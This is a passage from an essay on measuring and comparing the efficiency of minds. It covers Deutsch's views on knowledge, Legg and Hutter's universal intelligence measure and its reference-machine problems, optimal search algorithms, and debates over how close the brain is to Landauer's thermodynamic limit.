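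Deutsch mentioned a harder case to Patel, the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 30 cities, a computer that tried a billion routes a second would need about 10,000 times the age of the universe to try every route. A computer a thousand times faster would still need ten times the age of the universe. A better method keeps, for each group of cities and each possible last stop, only the shortest route through the group that ends there. At a billion steps a second it finishes in about two minutes, but it has to store nearly eight billion partial routes.

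The extreme form of trading memory for time in this way is a lookup table, which stores every answer in advance. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) compares it to knowing a value by heart, and reports Aaronson's point that a table of replies for every conversation of limited length would be finite but too large for the observable universe. There are more possible 60-character messages made only of letters and spaces than there are atoms in that universe. A machine with unlimited memory could therefore match any mind's conversation without any method of thinking, so what is possible "given enough memory" tells us very little about efficiency.

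The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued over the same condition in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun called human generality an illusion and pointed out that we are bad at chess because we lack the memory to search through many moves. Hassabis replied that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains are approximately such systems. These claims are compatible, because LeCun's example concerns how much memory a task requires, and Hassabis was talking about what a system can learn when it has enough.

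### Whether a better method is knowledge

The two sorting programs ran on the same machine at the same speed, and memory didn't explain the difference between them either. So either the method counts as knowledge, or Deutsch's three differences are not the only ones. He seems to count it as knowledge. In Walker's dialogue he says that a universal machine lacks knowledge, and that the real problem is creating the knowledge needed to write the program. His 2019 essay attributes every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 to ingenious ways of confining the search to promising moves. He also counts inborn routines as knowledge, such as those that let a wolf run between trees it has never seen before. A participant in *Creative blocks*, a LessWrong discussion of another of his essays, similarly describes creativity as a search that becomes more efficient as the searcher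 learns from earlier problems.

If methods are knowledge in this wide sense, Deutsch can accept an efficiency gap of any size and still deny that minds differ in kind. His 2012 essay already says that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people. But if knowledge includes every method, the claim that minds differ only in speed, memory and knowledge rules out very little. It mainly implies that whatever makes one mind better could in principle be passed on to another.

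Some methods are easy to pass on. Anyone can learn in a few minutes how to merge piles of cards, and then gets the method's full benefit. But suppose a machine could learn languages from a tenth of the examples a person needs. We might memorise a complete description of its method and still learn languages at our old rate, because following the description with pencil and paper would take far too long. To benefit, we would have to change or extend our brains.

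Deutsch argues that any technology which lets machines think faster will speed up human thought too, and that people have used technology to assist their thinking since the invention of writing. Patel doubted that we can expand the speed and memory of brains so easily. Writing is good evidence for Deutsch's view about memory, but such tools are weaker evidence about speed, since someone with a calculator gets products sooner but decides what to multiply at the same pace as before. Until brains and computers are connected much more closely, a fast machine would keep its advantage over the people who use it.

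The argument also covers only minds that can create explanations. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, an essay by a defender of Deutsch, argues that language models can't do this because they only remix what people have written. Even if that is true, it doesn't limit how efficient they can be at the tasks they can do. Chess programs don't create explanations, yet they play chess far better than people do.

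### A year at a thousand times the speed

A scientist who differed from her colleagues only in thinking a thousand times faster, like Aaronson's speeded-up Einstein, would do a thousand years of thinking in one calendar year. She would read a book in 18 seconds that takes an ordinary reader five hours. But an hour's delay would feel like six weeks to her, and listening to a colleague talk for a minute would feel like nearly 17 hours.

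How much she finishes depends on how much of her work consists of waiting. If a share *w* of a project's normal duration goes on waiting for the outside world, and the rest on thinking, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/1,000).

Engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law.

| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up of the whole project | Time for a ten-year project |
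|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | under 4 days |
| 1% | 91 | 40 days |
| 10% | 9.9 | 1 year |
| 50% | 2 | 5 years |

A proof in pure mathematics might belong in the top row, and a new drug near the bottom. In his dialogue with Deutsch, Pinker repeated his point about clinical trials. Deutsch agreed and added that an AI would need experiments to improve its own hardware, and that "these experiments can't be done instantaneously, no matter how fast it thinks." Both therefore thought runaway improvement was implausible.

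The table supports them for hardware and medicine, but it assumes that the fast scientist organises her work as a slow one would. With subjective years to think between results, she could get more out of existing data and design experiments that settle several questions at once. She could also run a hundred trials side by side if she had enough money for the laboratories and enough patients volunteered. Some improvements need no laboratory, as the sorting programs show. If she were a program, she might copy herself to get more done, though Deutsch points out that she would have to share her hardware with every running copy.

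More thinking time doesn't guarantee more discoveries, either. Deutsch believes that our ancestors were able to think creatively for hundreds of thousands of years but changed almost nothing, because their cultures suppressed new ideas. He also told Patel that physicists could have invented quantum computers in the 1930s if theoretical physics had not become rigid in the 1920s. If he is right, a fast thinker would depend heavily on good criticism. She would have to supply most of it herself, because a month spent waiting for an ordinary referee to review a paper would be 83 years of thinking time for her.

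## Mathematical measures that rank every agent

Even if Deutsch is right about what minds could eventually understand, that doesn't tell us how well one mind does compared with another. Some computer scientists have tried to measure this by assigning a single number to every possible agent, human or not. The best-known proposal is *Universal Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007). They condensed definitions of intelligence from psychologists and others into the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then turned this phrase into a formula.

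### The formula

An agent can be anything that receives signals and chooses actions, such as a program or a person pushing buttons. Its environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Almost any game, test or problem can take this form. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent earns a dollar if it correctly guesses the number of heads. Always guessing one head is best if the coins are fair, but an agent that notices a bias can do better by changing its guess.

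The universal intelligence of an agent π, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>.

Here V is the expected total reward of π in the environment μ. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V is always between 0 and 1. The sum runs over E, the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance.

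K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A long string of identical bits has low complexity, but a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The environment's weight is the factor 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer that 10 comes next, although the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits and gives 58. With these weights, an agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average.

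The formula ranks some simple agents as we would expect. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue also scores very low, because it does well only at chess, which has a small weight. A program that only records which actions have led to reward after each observation scores higher than Deep Blue, and higher still if it remembers two steps instead of one. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, scores highest. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by simplicity, and chooses the action with the greatest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Hutter didn't know where humans would rank, since much of the human brain specialises in processing signals from human senses.

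### Two agents in three environments

Suppose there are only three environments, and an agent can only choose left or right in each. The first rewards it for always going left, and the second for alternating. The third is a maze with an irregular series of turns. Suppose the shortest programs for these environments are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. Real programs are much longer, but the calculation is the same.

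The Learner knows nothing in advance but quickly picks up simple patterns. The Specialist has memorised the turns of the maze and repeats them everywhere, which earns it about half the available reward in the other two environments.

| Environment | Weight | Learner's score | Specialist's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Alternating | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 1/8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
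| **Weighted sum** | | **0.66** | **0.50** |

The Learner has a higher universal intelligence, although neither agent dominates the other. The maze would matter far less with realistic programs. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments of at most 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score, though nearly all environments are more complex. Skill at surgery or law would presumably add almost nothing to the score.

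The ratio between two scores isn't very informative either. Every agent scores less than 1, and one natural convention gives an agent that acts at random a score of 1/2. Under that convention, no agent could score twice as high as the random agent. So when people say that a machine could be a thousand times as intelligent as a human, they can't mean the ratio of these scores.

### The choice of reference machine

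The length of a program depends on the computer it is written for, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. A different machine could have a built-in command for the maze. On that machine, a program for the maze would be 1 bit long, one for the alternating environment 2 bits and one for the always-left environment 3 bits. The maze would then have a weight of 1/2 and the always-left environment a weight of 1/8. The Learner's score would fall to 0.36 and the Specialist's would rise to 0.69, reversing the ranking even though both agents behave as before.

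Legg and Hutter pointed out that any universal machine can simulate any other, so changing machines lengthens every program by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the simulator. This matters little for the complexity of a long string, but each added bit halves a program's weight, so even a 20-bit simulator could change weights by a factor of about a million. They accepted that the ranking of agents could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

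Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a badly chosen reference machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on its first action. They describe an environment in which one first action leads to "heaven", where the reward is 1 forever, and the other leads to "hell", where it is 0 forever. Their reference machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and multiplies all the original weights by 0.001. An agent that chooses heaven then scores more than 0.999, and any other agent scores less than 0.001.

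We can add this environment to the toy example. If left leads to heaven, and the Specialist happens to go left first while the Learner goes right, the Specialist scores 0.9995 and the Learner 0.0007. The Specialist is now about 1,500 times as intelligent because of one arbitrary move. The new machine doesn't have to be very different from the old one, because multiplying a weight by 0.001 is roughly the same as adding ten bits to a program.

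Leike and Hutter bring AIXI's score as close to zero as they like by making its first action the one that leads to hell. They also prove that for any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing, there is a reference machine that gives it almost the highest possible score. AIXI relies on a reference machine to form its expectations, and a bad one can make it dogmatic. If it starts out nearly certain that departing from some routine leads to hell, it will never test this belief while the routine brings tolerable rewards. When predicting bits, for example, it could stick to a routine that gets only a third of them right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

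Leike and Hutter designed these machines to produce bad results, and they call them unnatural. Their result doesn't show that switching between reasonable machines would much change how humans and chess programs rank. But nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are reasonable. The mathematician Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily machines can simulate one another, but his method needed an equilibrium that doesn't exist. We could require a machine that a standard computer can simulate with a short program, but then we would have to choose the standard computer.

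Dropping the weights and relying on dominance doesn't help, because Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. Wherever two agents first behave differently, some environment rewards one choice forever and punishes the other. C, who translated letters and mended circuits faster than A and B, would no longer dominate them if the list included a job that paid only for slowness. So anyone who claims a machine could be better than humans at everything has to mean everything on a limited list of tasks.

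A sensible list of environments would probably reflect the world we live in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because agents that already know a lot about Earth do better here. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a similar economic argument. It supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Weighting environments by how often they occur would make the measure less universal but more useful for predicting which agent would do better.

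### Counting the agent's resources

The formula also ignores how much computation, energy or money an agent uses. A gigantic lookup table would score as well as an elegant program that behaved identically. Legg and Hutter left these out deliberately. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They treat "efficiency of intelligence", or intelligence per unit of computation, as a separate goal for AI research. Their measure does give higher scores to agents that need little experience, since slow learners miss rewards while they are learning.

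Dividing Υ by the computation used would not be a good fix. If the random agent scores 1/2 and uses almost no computation, it would rank as more efficient than nearly every other agent.

Another repair changes the definition of complexity. Leonid Levin's *Kt* complexity adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior gives more weight to environments that a computer can simulate quickly. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests restating Legg and Hutter's definition with the Speed Prior to make it easier to calculate. José Hernández-Orallo had already used *Kt* in the C-Test, a set of letter puzzles with calculated difficulties. For example, continuing "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9. Legg and Veness also worked towards a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). These changes account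 for the time needed to run the environment but not the time the agent spends thinking.

The mathematician Warren Smith's measure does count the agent's time. *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (abbreviated version)* (Smith, 2006) proposes tests in which an agent answers one problem after another and accumulates points, so a slow agent has fewer points at any given moment. One agent is more intelligent than another if it dominates the other on these tests in the long run. But the long run has no time limit, so an agent that needs a million years to start doing well could still count as more intelligent than one that does well from the start.

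*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) explains that the framework behind AIXI assumes an agent with perfect memory and vast computing power that can't modify itself. In a more radical approach, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring replaced this framework with "space-time-embedded intelligence", in which the agent's memory and computation are part of the world it acts in. This is more realistic, but the results still depend on which worlds we consider likely.

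### The fastest general problem-solver

We could ask whether there is a most efficient way to solve problems in general, instead of ranking all agents. In 1973 Levin found a method that comes close to being the most efficient for problems whose answers are easy to check. Finding the factors of a large number is hard, for example, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them.

Levin search runs every program at once and checks each one's output. A program *l* bits long gets 2<sup>−*l*</sup> of the computing time. If such a program finds the answer and checks it in time *t*, the search finishes within 2<sup>*l*</sup> × *t*. The factor 2<sup>*l*</sup> does not depend on the size of the problem, so computer scientists call the method optimal up to a constant.

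The constant can be enormous. If the best program is 60 bits long (less than eight characters of ordinary text) and takes one second to run, Levin search is guaranteed to finish only within about 37 billion years.

A later method removes this factor and also covers problems whose answers are hard to check. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, starts from an exact specification of a problem, such as a slow program that solves it. His algorithm divides its time between three jobs:

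- It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs, looking for any that show that some program gives the same answers within a stated time limit.
- It spends another 10% calculating those time limits for the case at hand.
- It spends the remaining 80% running the program with the lowest limit found so far.

For any program with such a proof, Hutter's algorithm needs at most

5*t* + *d* × *s* + *c*,

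where *t* is the program's time limit, *s* is the time needed to calculate that limit, and *d* and *c* are constants that don't depend on the size of the case. Hutter's example is multiplying two square tables of numbers with *n* rows each. The standard method takes about 2*n*³ steps. If there is a provably correct method that takes about *n*² log *n* steps, Hutter's algorithm will eventually take at most about five times as long as that method, even if no human ever discovers it.

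The problem is that "eventually" can take far too long. For a proof *L* bits long, *c* is roughly 40 × 2<sup>*L*+1</sup> × *L*², ignoring a further constant. A proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, makes *c* about 10<sup>309</sup> steps. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have done fewer than 10<sup>36</sup>. Hutter notes that the algorithm can store the proofs it has found, so it needs to do this work only once for each kind of problem. In that respect it resembles research, which takes a lot of work even when the resulting method is easy to use.

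Smith proves that a universal competitor also exists for his intelligence tests, but the time it needs grows exponentially with the length of its rival's code. He argues that even a better search couldn't avoid this in the worst case, because finding the best program would sometimes amount to guessing the secret key of a cipher. Most experts believe that good ciphers can't be broken much faster than by trying every key.

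With most problems that minds face, unlike ciphers, we can tell that one attempt is better than another and improve on it. People also inherit useful knowledge from evolution and from other people, so they don't have to start with every possible program. Hutter hopes that cleverer ways of finding proofs could shrink the constants, and he notes that versions of Levin search have solved some difficult machine-learning problems.

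His theorem also requires an exact specification of the problem, and he says it doesn't help at all with poorly specified ones. It could apply to multiplying tables or proving theorems, but not to raising a child or deciding which problem to work on. Even where it applies, we can infer little from it about differences between real minds, because two problem-solvers can both be optimal up to a constant while one takes a second and the other takes longer than the age of the universe.

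### Problems with no fastest program

In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, there is another that is much faster on all but a finite number of inputs. The speed-up can be as large as we like. For instance, each program might need 2<sup>*t*</sup> steps where a faster one needs only *t*. Hutter avoids contradicting this with his own result by excluding programs that nobody could prove correct.

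Blum's theorem assumes that inputs and programs can be as long as we like, but both are limited for any physical mind. Only finitely many programs fit into a finite memory, and a mind meets only finitely many problems in its life, so one of those programs must be at least as fast as all the others on those problems. Blum also constructed his problems specially for the proof. Because of his theorem, we shouldn't assume that a perfectly efficient mind exists in the abstract, but we can still compare two real minds, and the theorem doesn't imply that a real mind could keep getting faster forever.

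### No free lunch

Under the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, all search methods do equally well on average across all possible problems if each problem has the same weight. The theorem seems to cast doubt on the idea of a generally efficient mind.

A similar result holds for prediction. Suppose all eight three-digit sequences of 0s and 1s are equally likely, and we have seen 1, 1. The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so someone who expects patterns to continue does no better than someone who expects them to break. But if 111 is twice as likely as 110, the person who expects patterns to continue is right two thirds of the time.

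Bruce Edmonds argued that the theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that it doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't give all environments the same weight. The same reply works for the real world, because it has regularities. The sun rises every day, and objects fall when we drop them. If every sequence of events were equally likely, there would be no such regularities, and nobody could learn anything.

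The theorem shows that a mind can't learn well without assumptions that suit its world. The dogmatic versions of AIXI fail because their assumptions don't suit the world they are in. Legg and Hutter left open whether another theorem of this kind might limit how well computable agents can do on their measure, though they knew of none.

### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

More recent authors have proposed alternatives to Legg and Hutter's measure. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions, including success at earning rewards and efficiency at learning. Chen prefers a definition that combines predicting the future accurately with benefiting from the predictions. This explains why an agent that foresees everything but never acts on it seems less than fully intelligent. But we still need to decide how much each ability counts.

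Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, doubts that definitions of artificial general intelligence are competing attempts to measure the same thing. Some are based on performance on many tasks, and some on having the same range of abilities as a well-educated adult. François Chollet's is based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and is the only one of the three directly about efficiency. A system could therefore meet one definition and fail another without anyone being wrong about what it can do.

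Bennett's proposal in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) takes the most account of resources. Bennett thinks the intelligence of software should not be measured separately from the machine that runs it, since the same program can behave differently on different hardware. On his definition, one whole system is more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and some others. He intends this to cover how quickly a system adapts and how much energy it needs. Like dominance, the definition leaves some pairs of systems unranked. Bennett considers the need for so much data and energy the main obstacle for current AI.

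## Brains compared with each other and with the limits of physics

Brains allow a more direct comparison than formulas do, because many use similar amounts of energy but achieve very different things. A human brain uses about 20 watts and is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. According to *Information thermodynamics* (2024), a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons, so a human brain probably uses only a few times as much energy as a chimpanzee's. Yet humans have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees use only simple tools.

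Brain size explains little of the difference in intelligence between species. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience at length, writes that elephants have about 250 billion neurons and humans about 80 billion. Most of an elephant's neurons lie outside the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in reasoning. But the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, compared with about 20 billion in a human's.

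### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky concludes that humans and chimpanzees differ mostly in how their brains work. He argues that if quadrupling the size of an early hominid's brain had been enough to produce a human, evolution would have needed much less time, because strong selection can change an organ's size quickly. He also sees no sign that better brains became steadily harder to produce. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and brains did not have to grow a hundredfold. This counts against the view that each further gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware.

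Yudkowsky also argues from the human brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's supply. If a mutation allowed the same thinking with 19% instead of 20%, and additional thinking were of little use, selection would favour a smaller brain that needed less food. Hominid brains grew instead, so he concludes that more thinking must have been worth the extra energy. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, in which more efficient lamps lead people to spend more on lighting in total. Yudkowsky admits that the argument gives no figure for the returns on additional thinking. Neanderthals may also have had larger brains than ours, which suggests that selection for size had weakened by then. And natural selection favours having more surviving children, which is a poor measure of thinking, since the mathematician John von Neumann, for example, had only one child.

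The usual reply is that culture explains the gap. No single person could design a Moon rocket from nothing. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and language lets each generation start from what the last one learned. Yudkowsky accepts that the more we attribute to population size and writing, the less we can attribute to individual brains. He considers a strong version of this reply, in which our ancestors crossed a threshold when they began to accumulate knowledge, and no later improvement could bring a comparable gain. Cannell holds a similar view. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* describes the human brain as a primate brain about three times larger than usual, which, with a childhood about three times longer, received roughly ten times as much training. Cannell thinks this was enough for language, and that a species can make the transition to language only once.

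Yudkowsky answers that we may be barely past the threshold. AIs might copy complete skills to each other, which people can't do by talking. He adds that printing seems to have brought larger gains than writing or speech, although people had been accumulating knowledge long before it. Still, the first small amount of accumulation could have mattered more than everything after it, and he concedes that records of past growth can hardly settle the question.

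Culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees with access to human culture don't learn to do science. Around 1950 the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home like a child, and she learned to say about four words. Chimpanzees in later projects learned more than a hundred signs, so Viki's difficulty was partly with speech, but none of them learned algebra. A person who grew up alone wouldn't learn it either. Since algebra takes both a human brain and a culture, we can't say what share of the achievement is due to each. We also can't say how many times more efficient than a chimpanzee a human is at algebra, because we would have to compare how long each takes, and the chimpanzee never succeeds.

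### The most and least productive people

Comparisons between people avoid some of these problems, since healthy adult brains are similar in size and energy use. Yudkowsky puts the correlation between brain size and IQ at about 0.3. Size would then account for roughly 9% of the variation in scores, and childhood nutrition or disease might explain part of that. Von Neumann did far more than twice as much science as an average person, though his brain was apparently less than twice the average size. Yudkowsky infers that something other than size can greatly increase scientific output.

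How much people's output varies depends on the work. In 1990 the psychologists John Hunter, Frank Schmidt and Michael Judiesch estimated that the top 1% of workers produce about 50% more than the average worker in simple jobs, and about 130% more in complex ones. Output varies even more in research. The physicist William Shockley reported in 1957 that some scientists published at least fifty times as much as others. He suggested that this is because publishing a paper takes several abilities, such as finding a good problem, recognising a result and persisting through revisions, and someone who lacks any one of them publishes nothing, so the abilities multiply. A scientist who was 50% better than a colleague at each of eight abilities would publish 1.5<sup>8</sup>, or about 26, times as much. So a large gap in results doesn't require a large gap in any one ability. Papers are a crude measure,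 though, and scientists who succeed early get more money and better colleagues, so part of the gap doesn't come from differences between their brains.

In 1988 the psychologist Richard Haier and his colleagues gave eight volunteers a difficult test of abstract reasoning and measured their brains' energy use by tracking glucose with a PET scanner. Those with higher scores used less glucose. This led to the neural efficiency hypothesis that more intelligent people solve the same problems with less brain activity. In 1992 Haier's group found that people's brains used less glucose after several weeks of practice at the computer game Tetris, although they played much better.

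Eight people is a very small sample, and later results were mixed. Aljoscha Neubauer and Andreas Fink reviewed the research in 2009 and found the effect mainly in frontal areas of the brain, on tasks of easy or moderate difficulty. On very hard tasks, more able people sometimes showed more activity, perhaps because they kept trying. Even where the hypothesis holds, the energy savings are small. Hard thinking raises the whole brain's energy use by a few per cent at most, so the brains of two people who work for an hour use nearly the same amount. If one of them solves ten times as many problems, she is about ten times as efficient per joule, almost entirely because she solves more problems and not because her brain uses less energy.

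### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

kT ln 2

of energy as heat. Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin, *T* is the absolute temperature, and ln 2 is about 0.69. To erase a bit is to set a memory cell to 0 whatever it held before, so that two possible states become one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't let the total number of possible states fall, so the number has to rise somewhere else, and it does so when the cell's surroundings warm up.

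At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. A 20-watt brain working at this limit could erase about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the energy of one switching operation in a modern computer at about 10<sup>−17</sup> joules, a few thousand times the minimum.

The limit applies only to steps that lose information. A reversible computer, which would keep enough information to run every step backwards, could in theory use less energy. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (2025) analyses networks that reach an answer by settling into a state of low energy, as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. If such a network settles slowly enough, reaching the answer requires no work. Only writing the learned values into its memory has a minimum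 energy requirement, a few *kT* for each value. Landauer's formula therefore gives the minimum energy needed for each erasure, but not the number of erasures a problem requires.

### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay from late 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that the brain's computation is "something like half a million times less efficient" than the limit for its temperature. His reason was that neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre before it can carry another signal. He contrasted this with ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes fuel for cells, which may be close to 100% efficient but is over 1.5 billion years old, much older than general intelligence. The passage includes no calculation. Dividing the limit of 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> single-bit erasures a second by half a million gives about 10<sup>16</sup>,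 so the figure is right if the brain does the equivalent of about 10<sup>16</sup> erasures a second.

Cannell thinks the figure matters for how fast AI could advance. If the brain is a million times less efficient than practical hardware could be, engineers who matched it could still improve their machines about a millionfold. He estimates this would take perhaps two decades at the usual pace of chip progress, and that advanced AI might do it much faster. If the brain is near the limit, engineers would use up most of the possible gains by matching it.

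Cannell argues that any useful computer needs more energy per bit than Landauer's minimum of *kT* ln 2, which is about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature. Heat makes particles jostle, so a bit with too little energy behind it can flip by accident. He calculates that a bit needs about 0.1 electronvolts to keep errors down to one in a hundred, and about 1 electronvolt, some 50 times Landauer's minimum, to be really reliable.

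Cannell then uses these energy figures to estimate how much power the brain would need. He treats a nerve fibre as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each using the energy of one bit to pass a bit along. At about 10<sup>−19</sup> joules per tile, a billion metres of fibre carrying ten bits a second would need about 1 watt. He counts each signal across a synapse, the junction between two neurons, as a multiplication of two numbers at eight-bit precision. The brain would do this with charged particles instead of digits, and because the particles are noisy, it would need about 100,000 of them for each multiplication. This adds between 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain. Since Cannell takes the brain's actual consumption to be about 10 watts, he concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a brain of its size.

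### Objections to Cannell

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply from April 2023, rejects each step. A more reliable bit needs more energy to hold it in place, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Only *kT* ln 2 has to escape as heat, however reliable the bit is. Michael Frank, whose paper Cannell cites, makes the same point, and the equation Cannell uses comes from a passage where Frank temporarily assumes all the energy is lost.

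The multiplication doesn't have to use noisy particles either. Two eight-bit numbers contain 16 bits, so the minimum energy needed to multiply them digitally is less than 16 times Landauer's minimum, or 0.32 electronvolts. Cannell's method uses about 6,000 electronvolts, more than 18,000 times as much. Wiring moves bits from place to place, and no law sets a minimum energy for moving a bit. A hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using energy.

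Cannell replied that he had meant conventional computers, which lose a bit's whole energy each time they erase it, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently. He considers reversible computers a remote prospect, and most statistical physicists regard them as a non-starter, according to *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. But if the obstacle is that optical or superconducting parts are impractical, Cannell has shown a limit that future engineers might overcome, rather than one set by the second law of thermodynamics, which nobody expects to overcome.

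Cannell's estimate for wiring has a more serious problem, because ordinary cables already do better than his minimum. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* is the organiser's report on a prize for checking his work. One participant calculated that a 100-metre commercial coaxial cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) as heat per bit per millimetre, while Cannell's lower bound was about 10. Another participant, Steven Byrnes, explained that the picture of tiles is wrong because a signal entering a short wire on a chip raises the voltage along the whole wire almost at once, so no tile has to copy a bit from its neighbour. The organiser, who had once given a talk in favour of Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it.

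A copper cable isn't a nerve fibre, and these objections don't show that living cells could do better. Wolpert presumes that evolution has highly optimised the brain's use of energy, because the brain needs so much of it. Signals seem to account for most of the energy used in thinking. In a paper listed in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* (2023), William Levy and Victoria Calvert find that communication uses 35 times as much energy as computation in the human cortex.

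The physicist Jess Riedel, on the other hand, thinks the brain's computation is very unlikely to be anywhere near Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, he mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. Wolpert and Riedel could both be right, because the brain may be close to the best that evolution could build from cells and salt water and still be very far from what physics allows.

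### How much computing the brain does

Any figure for how far the brain is from Landauer's limit depends on how much computing we think the brain does. The most thorough estimate is in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), for which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. The report estimates how many floating-point operations a second (FLOP/s) would be enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software.

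Carlsmith's main method counts what a simulation of the brain would have to reproduce. Roughly 10<sup>14</sup> signals arrive at the brain's synapses each second, give or take a factor of ten, and he allows between 1 and 100 FLOP for the effects of each one. This gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Another method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, such as the retina, and scales up the computation they use to the whole brain. He gives this method less weight because it isn't clear how well the programs match what that part does or how typical it is of the rest of the brain.

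He also used Landauer's limit to set an upper bound on how much computing the brain does. The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that this is like using the population of the world to bound the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. The bound is far too high to be a good estimate, but it does rule out arbitrarily large amounts.

Carlsmith concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for a computer to do the brain's tasks, and he puts the chance that it would need more than 10<sup>21</sup> at under 10%. He stresses that there is no scientific consensus. A program might also do these tasks more efficiently than the brain does, so his range isn't a minimum.

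Later estimates differ widely. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* gives about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second. Cannell puts 30 years of a person's brain activity at 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> a second. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives the highest figure, a maximum of 6.24 × 10<sup>18</sup>. If each operation erases one bit, we can calculate how far a 20-watt brain would be from Landauer's limit under several of these estimates.

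| Estimate | Operations per second | Energy used, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10<sup>13</sup> | 700 million |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10<sup>15</sup> | 7 million |
| *Scenarios and branch points* | 10<sup>16</sup> | 700,000 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10<sup>17</sup> | 70,000 |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | 6.24 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 1,100 |

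Yudkowsky's half a million falls within Carlsmith's range. But real operations may erase many bits or none, and the result depends on how many are assumed. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* assumes 128 bits per operation, which gives a minimum of 2.37 watts. It also counts only the roughly 3 watts that the brain spends on computing and communication, and concludes that the brain uses 1.26 times the minimum. With Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> operations instead, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 0.0004 watts, and the brain would be using about 8,000 times the minimum.

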